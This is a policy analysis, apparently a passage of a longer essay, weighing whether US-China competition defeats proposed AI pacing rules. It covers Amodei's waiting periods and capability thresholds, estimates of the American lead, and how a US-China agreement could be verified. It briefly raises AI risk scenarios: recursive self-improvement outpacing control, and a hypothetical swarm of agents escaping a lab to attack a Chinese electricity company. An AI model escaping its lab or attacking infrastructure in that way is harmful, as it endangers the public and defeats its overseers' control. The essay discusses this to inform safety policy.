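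In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the claim in Anthropic's *2028* paper that a government could deploy a new military AI capability within weeks. Ding has studied more than ten earlier technologies with many uses, and found that they took far longer to spread. Electricity changed armies over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than America if their models were equally good, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. This is hard to reconcile with Chan's account of China's strength in adoption, although downloads and robots don't measure use across all businesses.

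Ding is less convincing when he doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites a finding by Armstrong and colleagues that extra teams can sometimes reduce the danger. That finding is about the number of teams, and it holds only when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. When the teams know one another's capabilities, a larger lead makes the winner more careful.

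### Whose values shape AI

Defenders of the race objection reply that whichever country leads decides whose values shape AI. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes Amodei, who fears a Chinese lead because China is "currently autocratic and operates a high-tech surveillance state". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but sets out the argument for it fairly. AGI could do most human work and speed up technological progress. A country could use the resulting wealth and technology to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. An authoritarian state might then abolish free elections and make its control permanent.

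Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that if AI gives nobody such an advantage, losing is much less frightening because the losers can catch up. Defenders could still argue that Chinese values would spread through Chinese products, which Ding calls technological determinism and compares with the old belief that the internet would bring democracy to China and Russia. The American company Perplexity once offered a version of R1 further trained to remove its censorship, so a model's country of origin doesn't determine how it treats political questions.

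The case is stronger if AI does give its owner a decisive advantage, but then an American victory would also be dangerous for Americans. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a democratic America would be better than one led by China. But whoever controlled a superintelligence in America would have the same overwhelming power over other Americans, which would make a coup much easier. A race would also push the work into secrecy, leaving voters and courts little control over it. H in the inequality should therefore measure how much worse a Chinese lead would be than a lead by the America that would actually result, which may not be very democratic.

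### Why this matters most inside the labs

Ding's evidence on slow adoption is weakest for internal deployment. A lab that uses a new model to build the next one doesn't have to wait for an army or a factory to reorganise, though it still has to reorganise itself. Ding notes that three OpenAI engineers who built a product entirely with AI-written code spent their Fridays for a while clearing up the mess. But a commenter on his essay complained that Ding hardly considers recursive self-improvement, which Amodei thinks has already begun.

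Arbel and Tokson think self-improvement would give a lasting lead only if progress were exponential, and they expect diminishing returns and shortages of chips and electricity to prevent that. A rival would then catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves. They probably overstate China's advantage in electricity. They write that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has, but Chan says this took four years, which is still very fast.

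If this reply is wrong about diminishing returns, a lead of a few months could become decisive before outsiders noticed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that could agree to slow down together but can't see each other's internal AI systems. The longer a company keeps a new capability in-house, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement.

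The same speed would make the models harder to control. Amodei warns that self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". In November, he insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first but also asked for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two demands are consistent if a careful leader can move slowly enough to keep control and still stay ahead. But if AI is improving itself so fast that a few months could decide everything, mistakes in those months could also be impossible to undo.

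In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed building a lead and using part of it for safety. Amodei proposed much the same plan the next year. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack before America finished, and that Washington would want to use its lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. A law on internal deployment would not remove the danger of an attack, but it could commit the country in advance to using some of its lead for safety.

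## How long the strictest rules would delay a leader, and how long its lead is

A country can use part of its lead for safety and stay ahead only if the lead is longer than the delay. In the formula L − d + r, r is zero if China doesn't follow the rule, so the dispute is about the leader's delay, d, and its original lead, L. By the end of November 2026, Amodei had proposed rules specific enough to roughly estimate d. Several people have estimated L, but they measured different things.

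### What Amodei wants Congress to require

Amodei published his second essay on pacing on 30 November. It sets out five principles for a federal law, which according to Parekh would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. One of them, placing outside evaluators inside the labs, need not hold up research at all. The other four could:

- A company would have to assess the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and not only before release.
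- Government testers or licensed private ones would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of more capable models unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

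All four rules can apply before a company sells anything, so they cover work that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act largely leave unregulated. None requires a general pause, which Amodei still considers infeasible and undesirable. Congress may also take the rules seriously. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January and that their leaders want an AI bill, though the White House may resist one.

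The delay from a waiting period is much easier to estimate than the delay from the other rules, because its length is fixed. A tester's veto lasts until the tester is satisfied. A capability threshold holds a lab back until its safety work catches up, which might take a week or several years. If Congress set the thresholds low and safety research went badly, the delay could be longer than any lead. The thresholds are therefore the strictest part of the plan, even though the waiting period has had more attention.

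Congress would also have to decide what the thresholds measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. He wants labs to adopt common limits and to cross each one only when they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but he pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

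That omission can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A lab at its loss limit could keep improving its models this way. It could also spend the time looking for better training methods, as Anthropic has warned. Either would make the limit less safe, but the lab would also lose less of its lead.

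### What Anthropic adopted alone

Anthropic has started following weaker versions of these rules without waiting for a law. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei says the wait may grow longer.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff, some very senior, are now moving to safety work, after dozens moved from the main capability teams in recent months. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until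 it improves the classifiers that detect misuse.

The 14 days are far fewer than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone. Reuters sees this as a sign of the pressure on AI labs from investors and competitors. One would expect a shorter delay in a race between companies, since a lab that waits alone bears the whole disadvantage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantages of slowing down. Investors seem to have taken the news calmly, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, though share prices move for many reasons.

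These steps probably took little from the national lead, because it depends on the fastest American developer and other labs carried on. The day before Amodei's essay came out, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. A six-week delay to pretraining also doesn't necessarily put Anthropic six weeks behind, because its researchers can keep improving existing models and training methods in the meantime. Nobody outside the company can say how many days it lost by moving the staff, but the loss of senior researchers may matter out of proportion to their number.

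### How many days a wait costs

Researchers don't stop work during a waiting period. They go on using the previous model, so the lab loses only the extra speed that the new one would have given them:

days lost = waiting days × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)

Both speeds are multiples of the lab's pace before AI gave much help. Suppose the lab works at twice that pace with the old model and would work at 2.5 times that pace with the new one. In 60 days with the old model, it does as much research as it once did in 120. With the new model, it would have needed only 48 days (120 ÷ 2.5), so the wait delays its research by 12 days.

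| Waiting period | Days lost if speed would rise from 2 to 2.5 | Days lost if speed would rise from 2 to 4 | Most it could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| 60 days | 12 | 30 | 60 |
| 90 days | 18 | 45 | 90 |

The right-hand column shows the delay if a lab stopped all research during the waiting period and then resumed as planned. One waiting period can't delay the next model by more than this, however good the new model is. Other requirements needn't add to this delay, since evaluators could do their tests and risk assessments during the wait.

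Some evidence supports the old speed of 2. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

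That estimate is shaky, because it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

There is also a more mundane explanation. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by comparing the two companies' records in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off gain a year later. In that case, AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by less than METR thinks, and a wait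 probably sets a leader back less than the table suggests.

The new speeds of 2.5 and 4 are assumptions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a way to judge their plausibility. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment. She notes that models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. AI help with research speeds up only the methods, so for overall progress to double, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

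Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, making researchers four times as fast only doubles the rate of discovery, because they still have to wait for experiments. Allowing for uncertainty at the earlier step, Cotra estimates that AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as fast to double overall progress. She thinks the required speedup today may be about tenfold, since faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

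Under her assumptions, if the next model made researchers twice as fast as they are now, methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2), and overall progress would rise from 2 to about 2.6 or 2.7 times the original pace. A 60-day wait would then set the leader back roughly 15 days. A 30-day loss is possible but would take an enormous jump between models. Overall progress would have to reach 4 times the original pace, which would require one new model to make researchers about five times as fast as its predecessor did.

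The more a new model would speed up research, the more progress a lab loses by waiting to use it, and the more the wait slows the recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei. Both effects are small if the model would hardly speed up research. Whatever the speedup, evaluators get 60 days to study the model before it shapes its successor. In the modest case, the lab loses 12 days of progress during that time.

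### When the delays add up

If a lab trains four models a year that trigger the wait, then with the modest speed-up, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about 11 days a year, and a legal wait of 60 days would delay it by 48. If each of the four models doubled the speed of research, the 60-day wait would delay the lab by 120 days a year. But four doublings would take research from 2 to 32 times its original pace, and the case for slowing it in some way would then be very strong.

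Multiplying the delay per model by the number of models a year understates the loss if AI also shortens the time between models. Suppose a lab without a waiting period takes 120 days to build each model, or three a year. If a 60-day wait adds 12 days to each model, the lab loses 36 days. But if each model speeds up research by a quarter, and each takes the same amount of research to build, the next three take 96, 77 and 61 days. The lab then finishes four models in 354 days without the waits and 402 days with them, a delay of 48 days. The loss is larger still if each model is a bigger step than the one before.

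The extra loss disappears if each new model takes proportionally more research than the last, since the gaps between models then stay the same length. Cotra expects good ideas to get harder to find, but she still thinks the acceleration could compound very rapidly, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. So anyone who argues that a 60-day wait loses little should admit that the loss per year could rise, even if the loss per model stays small.

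A lab could also try to avoid the wait. It might improve its model in many small steps, so that no new version counts as significantly more capable than the last. Or it might argue that it was using the new model for safety research, even if the results also helped capabilities. Lorica thinks METR's findings make it more urgent to define AI-driven self-improvement. A loose definition would protect the leader's lead by making the rule ineffective.

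### How long the lead is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, gives the shortest recent estimate of the lead. Raschka used benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis to compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed models available to the public. He calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six.

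Epoch AI, a research group, found a wider gap in October. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't contradict Raschka. A model can come close on a broad set of tests and still lag at one difficult skill. The cybersecurity figure may be more useful for judging the race objection, because breaking into computer networks is one of the few abilities that could quickly change what one country can do to another.

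Both estimates compare downloadable models with closed ones, not China with America directly. They indicate the gap between the countries only because the best downloadable models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. If a Chinese company kept its strongest model closed, the estimates would leave it out.

According to Parekh, Amodei wrote that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the typical lead. Amodei knows what Anthropic has in-house, but he can't see what Chinese labs have. He also wants both a slowdown and tight export controls. A lead of six to twelve months supports both policies, because it is long enough for American labs to give up some of it and short enough to need protecting.

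In the modest case, 60-day waits would delay a leader by 48 days a year, so a three-month lead would last almost two years, a six-month lead almost four, and a twelve-month lead more than seven. In the extreme case of 120 days a year, a three-month lead would last about nine months, a six-month lead a year and a half, and a twelve-month lead three years. These estimates assume that the waits slow every American lab, that China has no such waits, and that nothing else changes the lead.

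Premise 3 of the race objection, that the lost time changes who leads, is therefore false for a single 60-day wait on every published estimate of the lead. It may eventually be true if the waiting requirement is permanent. Congress could reduce that danger by giving the rule an expiry date, or by suspending it if the lead fell below some minimum, though suspension would require officials to know how long the lead was.

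### Why unreleased models hide the real lead

A waiting period restricts what a lab does with a model it may not have released, but outsiders estimate the lead mostly from released ones. The two can differ a lot. If American labs keep a new model in-house for longer than Chinese labs do, the public gap understates America's lead:

real lead = public gap + months American labs hold models back − months Chinese labs hold theirs back

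Suppose the gap between public releases is three months. If American labs hold their models back for four months before release and Chinese labs for one, the real lead is six months. If those holding times are reversed, the lead is zero.

American labs hold back some of their best work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's data include an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. The evidence of acceleration at Anthropic also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

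Anthropic's pause on releases makes the public gap even harder to interpret. During the pause, Chinese models can catch up with Anthropic's public products even if the company's research is as far ahead as before, so a narrower gap wouldn't prove that safety rules were making the leader lose the race. Defenders of the rules can't assume a large hidden lead, though, because Chinese labs may also be using unreleased models, and there is no Chinese equivalent of METR's report on Anthropic.

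### What faster pretraining means for both sides

In November, OpenAI published the log-perplexity, a form of pretraining loss, of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

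The finding strengthens the race objection because each day of delay now means more lost improvement. On this measure, a 12-day delay today loses about as much improvement as a 12-week delay did in 2024. If a few weeks of research can produce a decisive new ability, the modest figures in the table may understate the risk of delay.

But the same finding may mean that America's lead is growing. If OpenAI improves its models as much in one month as it used to in seven, and a Chinese lab still moves at the old pace, OpenAI's lead grows by about six months each month. A leader could then accept a 60-day wait and still extend its lead. This holds only if Chinese labs don't speed up too, which they could do by copying American models or using their own AI in research. Faster progress also gives safety researchers less time to understand each model, which is the reason for a waiting period.

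The sevenfold figure is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that AI need not have caused the jump. OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Clearing such a backlog in a few months would look like a sudden acceleration, and further gains would follow as OpenAI used its spare computing power. The data fit this account fairly well, since Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

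There are also technical doubts about the sevenfold figure. OpenAI used only a small sample of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Broader measures of capability show no matching break. To explain the difference, METR offered the hypothesis on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the pieces of text they generate as they work, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For now, the sevenfold figure describes one stage of training at one company, so it should not go into the delay formula as a research speed.

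### A gift to China, or too weak to matter

Critics attacked Amodei's plans from both directions. Leavy (2026) wrote *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* in response to the September essay, before Amodei had proposed a waiting period. He thinks a country can win at AI either by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both.

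Leavy has a point about open-weight models. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months, and a developer can't recall weights that other people already have. Tests before release and a duty to withdraw dangerous models therefore burden a company more if it gives its models away. But the waiting period restricts research use, not publication. The November plan also covers only companies at or near the frontier, so an American open-weight model six months behind the frontier might be exempt.

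Under the plan, a 60-day wait would give China about 12 days per model in the modest case and 30 in the extreme one. That could decide the race to superintelligence if the two countries were a few weeks apart, but it would matter little if America were a year ahead. The capability thresholds give Leavy a better argument, because no one can say in advance how many months of delay they would cause.

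According to Mowshowitz, Amodei gives three answers to the China argument: America has other ways to slow China down, it must weigh the danger from China against the need for safety, and its advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions. Amodei also supports three bills as part of his case for restraining China: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. If such measures delayed China more than the waiting period delayed America, America's lead would grow despite the rule.

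Mowshowitz agrees with this answer but thinks Anthropic's safety standards are "still woefully inadequate". He thinks Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race. He also thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

Anthropic's 14-day wait does very little against a danger that close. A lab would lose about three days per model, which would postpone the danger by less than two weeks over a year, and Amodei himself calls the wait a small first step. A 60-day wait would allow more time for inspection, but in the modest case it would delay full self-improvement by only a month and a half. Capability thresholds could delay labs for as long as safety work takes, which might be longer than any published estimate of America's lead.

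## Whether a rival can be brought to match rules that cannot be imposed on it

Premise 2 of the race objection is that the rival is not subject to the rule. No American law can reach a model that a lab in Hangzhou trains and uses only in China, but Beijing could impose a similar rule on that lab. Washington might get Beijing to do so by threats and offers, by negotiating an agreement, or by slowing down first and hoping that China follows.

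According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), Amodei wrote on 6 December that the American industry shouldn't pause AI development except as part of a global pause that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try" because a pause could give researchers at least another year or two for safety work. A pause would go much further than the waiting periods and tests he wants Congress to require.

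### Threatening to throttle Chinese AI

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein expect China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want Washington to be ready to threaten China with restrictions that would slow its AI development, most obviously on trade in chips, in order to win a deal that slows both countries.

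An equal slowdown can look unfair to China. If both countries stop for six months, America keeps its whole lead, which reassures Americans who worry about the race. China, however, gives up six months in which it might have caught up, and a permanent slowdown would keep it behind for good.

A threat can lead a rival to accept a deal it would otherwise refuse. Suppose China is six months behind and expects to cut the gap to three if nothing changes. It would do better to refuse a deal that holds the gap at six. But if refusing would bring chip restrictions that push it twelve months behind, it would do better to accept, even though it would still be second.

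This works only if America would hold back once China agreed. Amodei also wants tight chip controls, but he wants them to lengthen the American lead, whatever Beijing does about pacing. A restriction that stays in place either way gives Beijing no reason to sign a deal. Washington can use a given chip control to stay ahead or offer to lift it in exchange for a slowdown, but it can't do both. Lifting it would also give up some of the lead that the deal was supposed to protect.

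AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes a possible middle course, in which Washington would peg the quality of the chips it exports to the performance of China's own chips and so keep a fixed advantage in computing power. Such sales could make a temporary deal more attractive to China. A permanent arrangement would run into Salib's problem again, because the fixed American advantage would keep China in second place.

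The threat to withhold chips also has to worry Beijing, and recent chip policy makes that doubtful. In December 2025, The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* criticized the Trump administration for giving China access to advanced chips for little in return, and said China didn't want them. AI Frontiers mentions reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s. Both accounts may be right, since Beijing has discouraged its labs from buying H200s. If so, the threat worries the companies more than the government that would have to sign the deal.

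Early in December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American technology controls as caught between deal-making with China and robust enforcement, and called a middle path more likely than either. That path would weaken Salib's threat, because Beijing has little reason to make concessions in exchange for relief from controls that Washington may relax anyway in a trade deal.

Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, objects to this way of bargaining. She wants safety talks kept separate from the rest of the economic contest, and writes that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". Her worry is practical. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, and an American threat to throttle Chinese AI would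 seem to confirm that warning. Salib could answer that, without pressure, China has no reason to accept second place.

He and Goldstein used to hope for a more cooperative approach. After DeepSeek released R1, Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, called international collaboration the rational American response. A month later, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they proposed that the two governments jointly back the world's best AI lab. A joint lab would deal with the second-place problem because both countries would have a stake in the leading lab. But it would require far more trust than either government has shown since.

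### What Trump and Xi agreed

In 2026, the American and Chinese governments said they would resume official talks on AI safety after two years without any. There were some signs of American interest. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a May column, notes that Bessent had named two risks for the leaders to discuss, the use of AI as a weapon and AI that runs out of control. Bessent also said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away.

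Expectations for Xi's visit to Washington in September were modest. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst dangers. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called on the two sides to share AI research and find a way to define urgent safety concerns.

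The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), issued on 25 September, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both the next day in almost the same words, but wrote "AI" instead of "SI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

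A hotline could matter a great deal in an emergency. Suppose a swarm of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face escaped from an American lab and attacked a Chinese electricity company. American officials could tell Beijing that it was an accident, and perhaps how to block the agents, before anyone in China took it for a deliberate attack by the American government.

But neither government's statement about the dialogue and the hotline limits training or internal deployment, provides for inspections, or promises that either side will hold back if the other does. So the rival's delay, r, was still zero in the formula for the lead, L − d + r. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) called the summit "short on breakthroughs" and contrasted Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears about AI, with Xi, who said that the technology must develop under human control. Trump would have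 to ask for a mutual slowdown, and he was less interested in one than Xi.

Thorbecke had a more modest goal. She wanted each side to learn enough about what the other fears, and what it is doing in response, that suspicion stops being an excuse for recklessness. Regular talks could achieve that. They could also help the two governments agree on what a rule would cover, which has to be settled before anyone can check compliance.

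### What inspectors would have to see

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other was doing so, but will race if it isn't. Verification gives each side that confidence but doesn't change what either wants, so if one country broke the agreement, the other would still want to break it too.

Large training runs are relatively easy to verify because they need so much equipment. A lab would need about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, in three months, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The chips and their cooling would draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. A rival can look for buildings and power lines of that size from space, and can track chip purchases, without anyone's permission.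 *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys both methods like these, which a country can use alone, and methods that need the other side's cooperation.

Chip tracking belongs mostly to the second group. A chip's reported location can show that it is still in the data centre where its owner registered it, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To tell which, inspectors would need records of how the owner used the chips, or at least of the traffic between them, since a training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks. Tracking also misses chips that nobody registered, including smuggled ones and, unless Beijing takes part, every chip Huawei makes.

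*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous AI research, while leaving people free to use the AI they already have. The limit on scale is easier to verify than the research ban, because a team of researchers with a promising idea and a modest number of chips is hard to tell apart from other office workers.

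Internal deployment is hard to monitor for the same reason. When a lab's staff use a new model to design its successor, the chips do the same kind of work as they do for customers. A lab could switch a few thousand chips from its public product to its own researchers overnight, and neither a satellite nor a location tag would detect the change. To verify a waiting period, an inspector must know which models exist, who has used them and for what purpose.

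*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes embedded evaluators as independent outsiders with access to a company's internal models, logs, processes and communications. Such evaluators could see whether researchers had used a new model before its waiting period was over. Judging whether the researchers had used it for safety work, which Anthropic's 14-day rule allows, would be harder and might require talking to the people involved.

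All this is much easier to arrange at a lab in San Francisco than at one in Hangzhou. A lab's logs record what its researchers are trying and what has worked, which is what a competitor would most like to know. Katzke and Futerman say that an ideal check would reveal only whether a country was complying. If a check exposes other secrets, a country may prefer an arms race. They think this would prevent a treaty on AI in general, but that the benefit of avoiding a race to superintelligence is large enough for states to accept a fairly high risk of exposure.

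That may be too hopeful about internal deployment. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence before publication, even though METR is American and Anthropic had given it access. Anthropic would be very unlikely to show a Chinese inspector more. Each country could instead rely on its own evaluators and send certificates to the other, but then each would have to trust the other's evaluators, who answer to the government they are supposed to check.

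Singer says that the science of verification is nascent and that it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how America might commit itself not to abuse powerful AI, lists open technical problems that countries would have to solve before they could prove to each other that their AI systems have certain properties. It adds that both better technology and better institutions could help.

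The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that Beijing wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat (NIPP, 2026). The institute expects that American companies would mostly obey a treaty because courts enforce the law, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not.

On modest assumptions about how much a new model speeds up research, a 60-day wait sets a leader back about 12 days per model. If China signed an agreement on waiting periods and then cheated, America would lose those 12 days, the same as if it had adopted the rule alone. Anyone willing to adopt the rule alone therefore has little to fear from Chinese cheating, provided that America can leave the agreement and made no concessions to get it. If Washington had relaxed its chip controls in exchange, China would keep the chips even though it had cheated.

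Cheating matters far more under a pause of a year or two than under a short delay on internal use, since a rival that secretly kept working through the long pause could erase the American lead by any published estimate. The short delay is the hardest agreement to verify, but the race objection is weakest there because a country that waits loses little ground even if its rival doesn't. The objection is strong against a long pause, though a long pause on big training runs is also easier to verify.

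### Stopping first and watching the rival

A country or company might also stop first, hoping that others will follow. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues against one version of this, which he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). He defines it as the view that stopping is the only ethical course for companies, their employees and countries, with no plan for what happens if others keep racing. On this view, a country worried about alignment should ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever it expects China to do.

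Alexander prefers Plan A, a global pause that would ideally last for decades, but wants to keep Plan C as a fallback in case the race continues. Under Plan C, the leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts. They would use that time to research alignment with the help of very advanced AI, and release their superintelligence just before a less careful competitor could build one. Alexander objects to SURA because careful companies that have stopped for good have no lead left to use in this way.

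Plan C closely resembles Amodei's 2025 proposal to build a lead and use part of it for safety, and it has the same weakness, which is that a company has to race to get the lead. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes this criticism in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), where he writes that Plan C is functionally almost the same as the openly jingoistic plan of beating everyone else. Alexander replied that his first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

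In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) thinks Alexander picked the weakest version of stopping first. In Irving's version, a leading lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research too. It defines the pause in its own terms, which is far easier than negotiating a common definition, and offers to adapt the definition as others join. Staff move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs. If others don't pause in response, the lab resumes training.

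Irving's pause reduces the damage that the race objection predicts. Suppose a country is six months ahead and pauses for two months. If its rival also pauses, the lead is still six months and premise 2 is false. If the rival carries on, the lead falls to four months and the leader resumes. With a 10% chance that the rival joins, the expected loss is 1.8 months. An open-ended pause would use up the whole lead in six months if the rival carried on.

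So a conditional pause defeats premise 3, that the lost time changes who leads, as long as the pause is shorter than the lead. The objection still has some force, because the rival will probably carry on, and the leader will then have slowed down alone and shortened its lead in exchange for two months of safety work. If China is as unlikely to follow as Amodei thinks, nearly all of the benefit has to come from that work, and the pause should be judged like any other unilateral rule with an end date.

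How likely the rival is to follow depends on what it wants. A rival that mainly wants the lead will keep working and gain the two months, but one that would prefer nobody to race has a reason to join, because its own restraint keeps the pause going. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both America and China. If they are right, and both governments agree, one country's example might be enough to get the other to follow.

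The leader also has to find out whether the rival has stopped. If Chinese labs hold their models back for a few months before release, new Chinese models will keep appearing during a two-month pause even if every lab in China has stopped training. A longer pause would give better evidence but use up more of the lead. Irving is writing mainly about companies, where this is less of a problem because staff change jobs and talk to each other.

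Irving sees a related difficulty in the more cautious promise to pause only if others do. Companies might make this promise more readily than they would simply stop, because it doesn't bind them if the others refuse. But to keep it, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they will respond, and Irving says companies tend not to act on such evidence. Each company could also wait indefinitely for the others to pause first. Amodei's position on a global pause is a promise of this sort, and so far it hasn't required anyone to stop.

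Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. He concedes that extreme forms of SURA could damage the fallback plan, but expects reasonable forms to help even with that plan.

### What companies promise if rivals are careless

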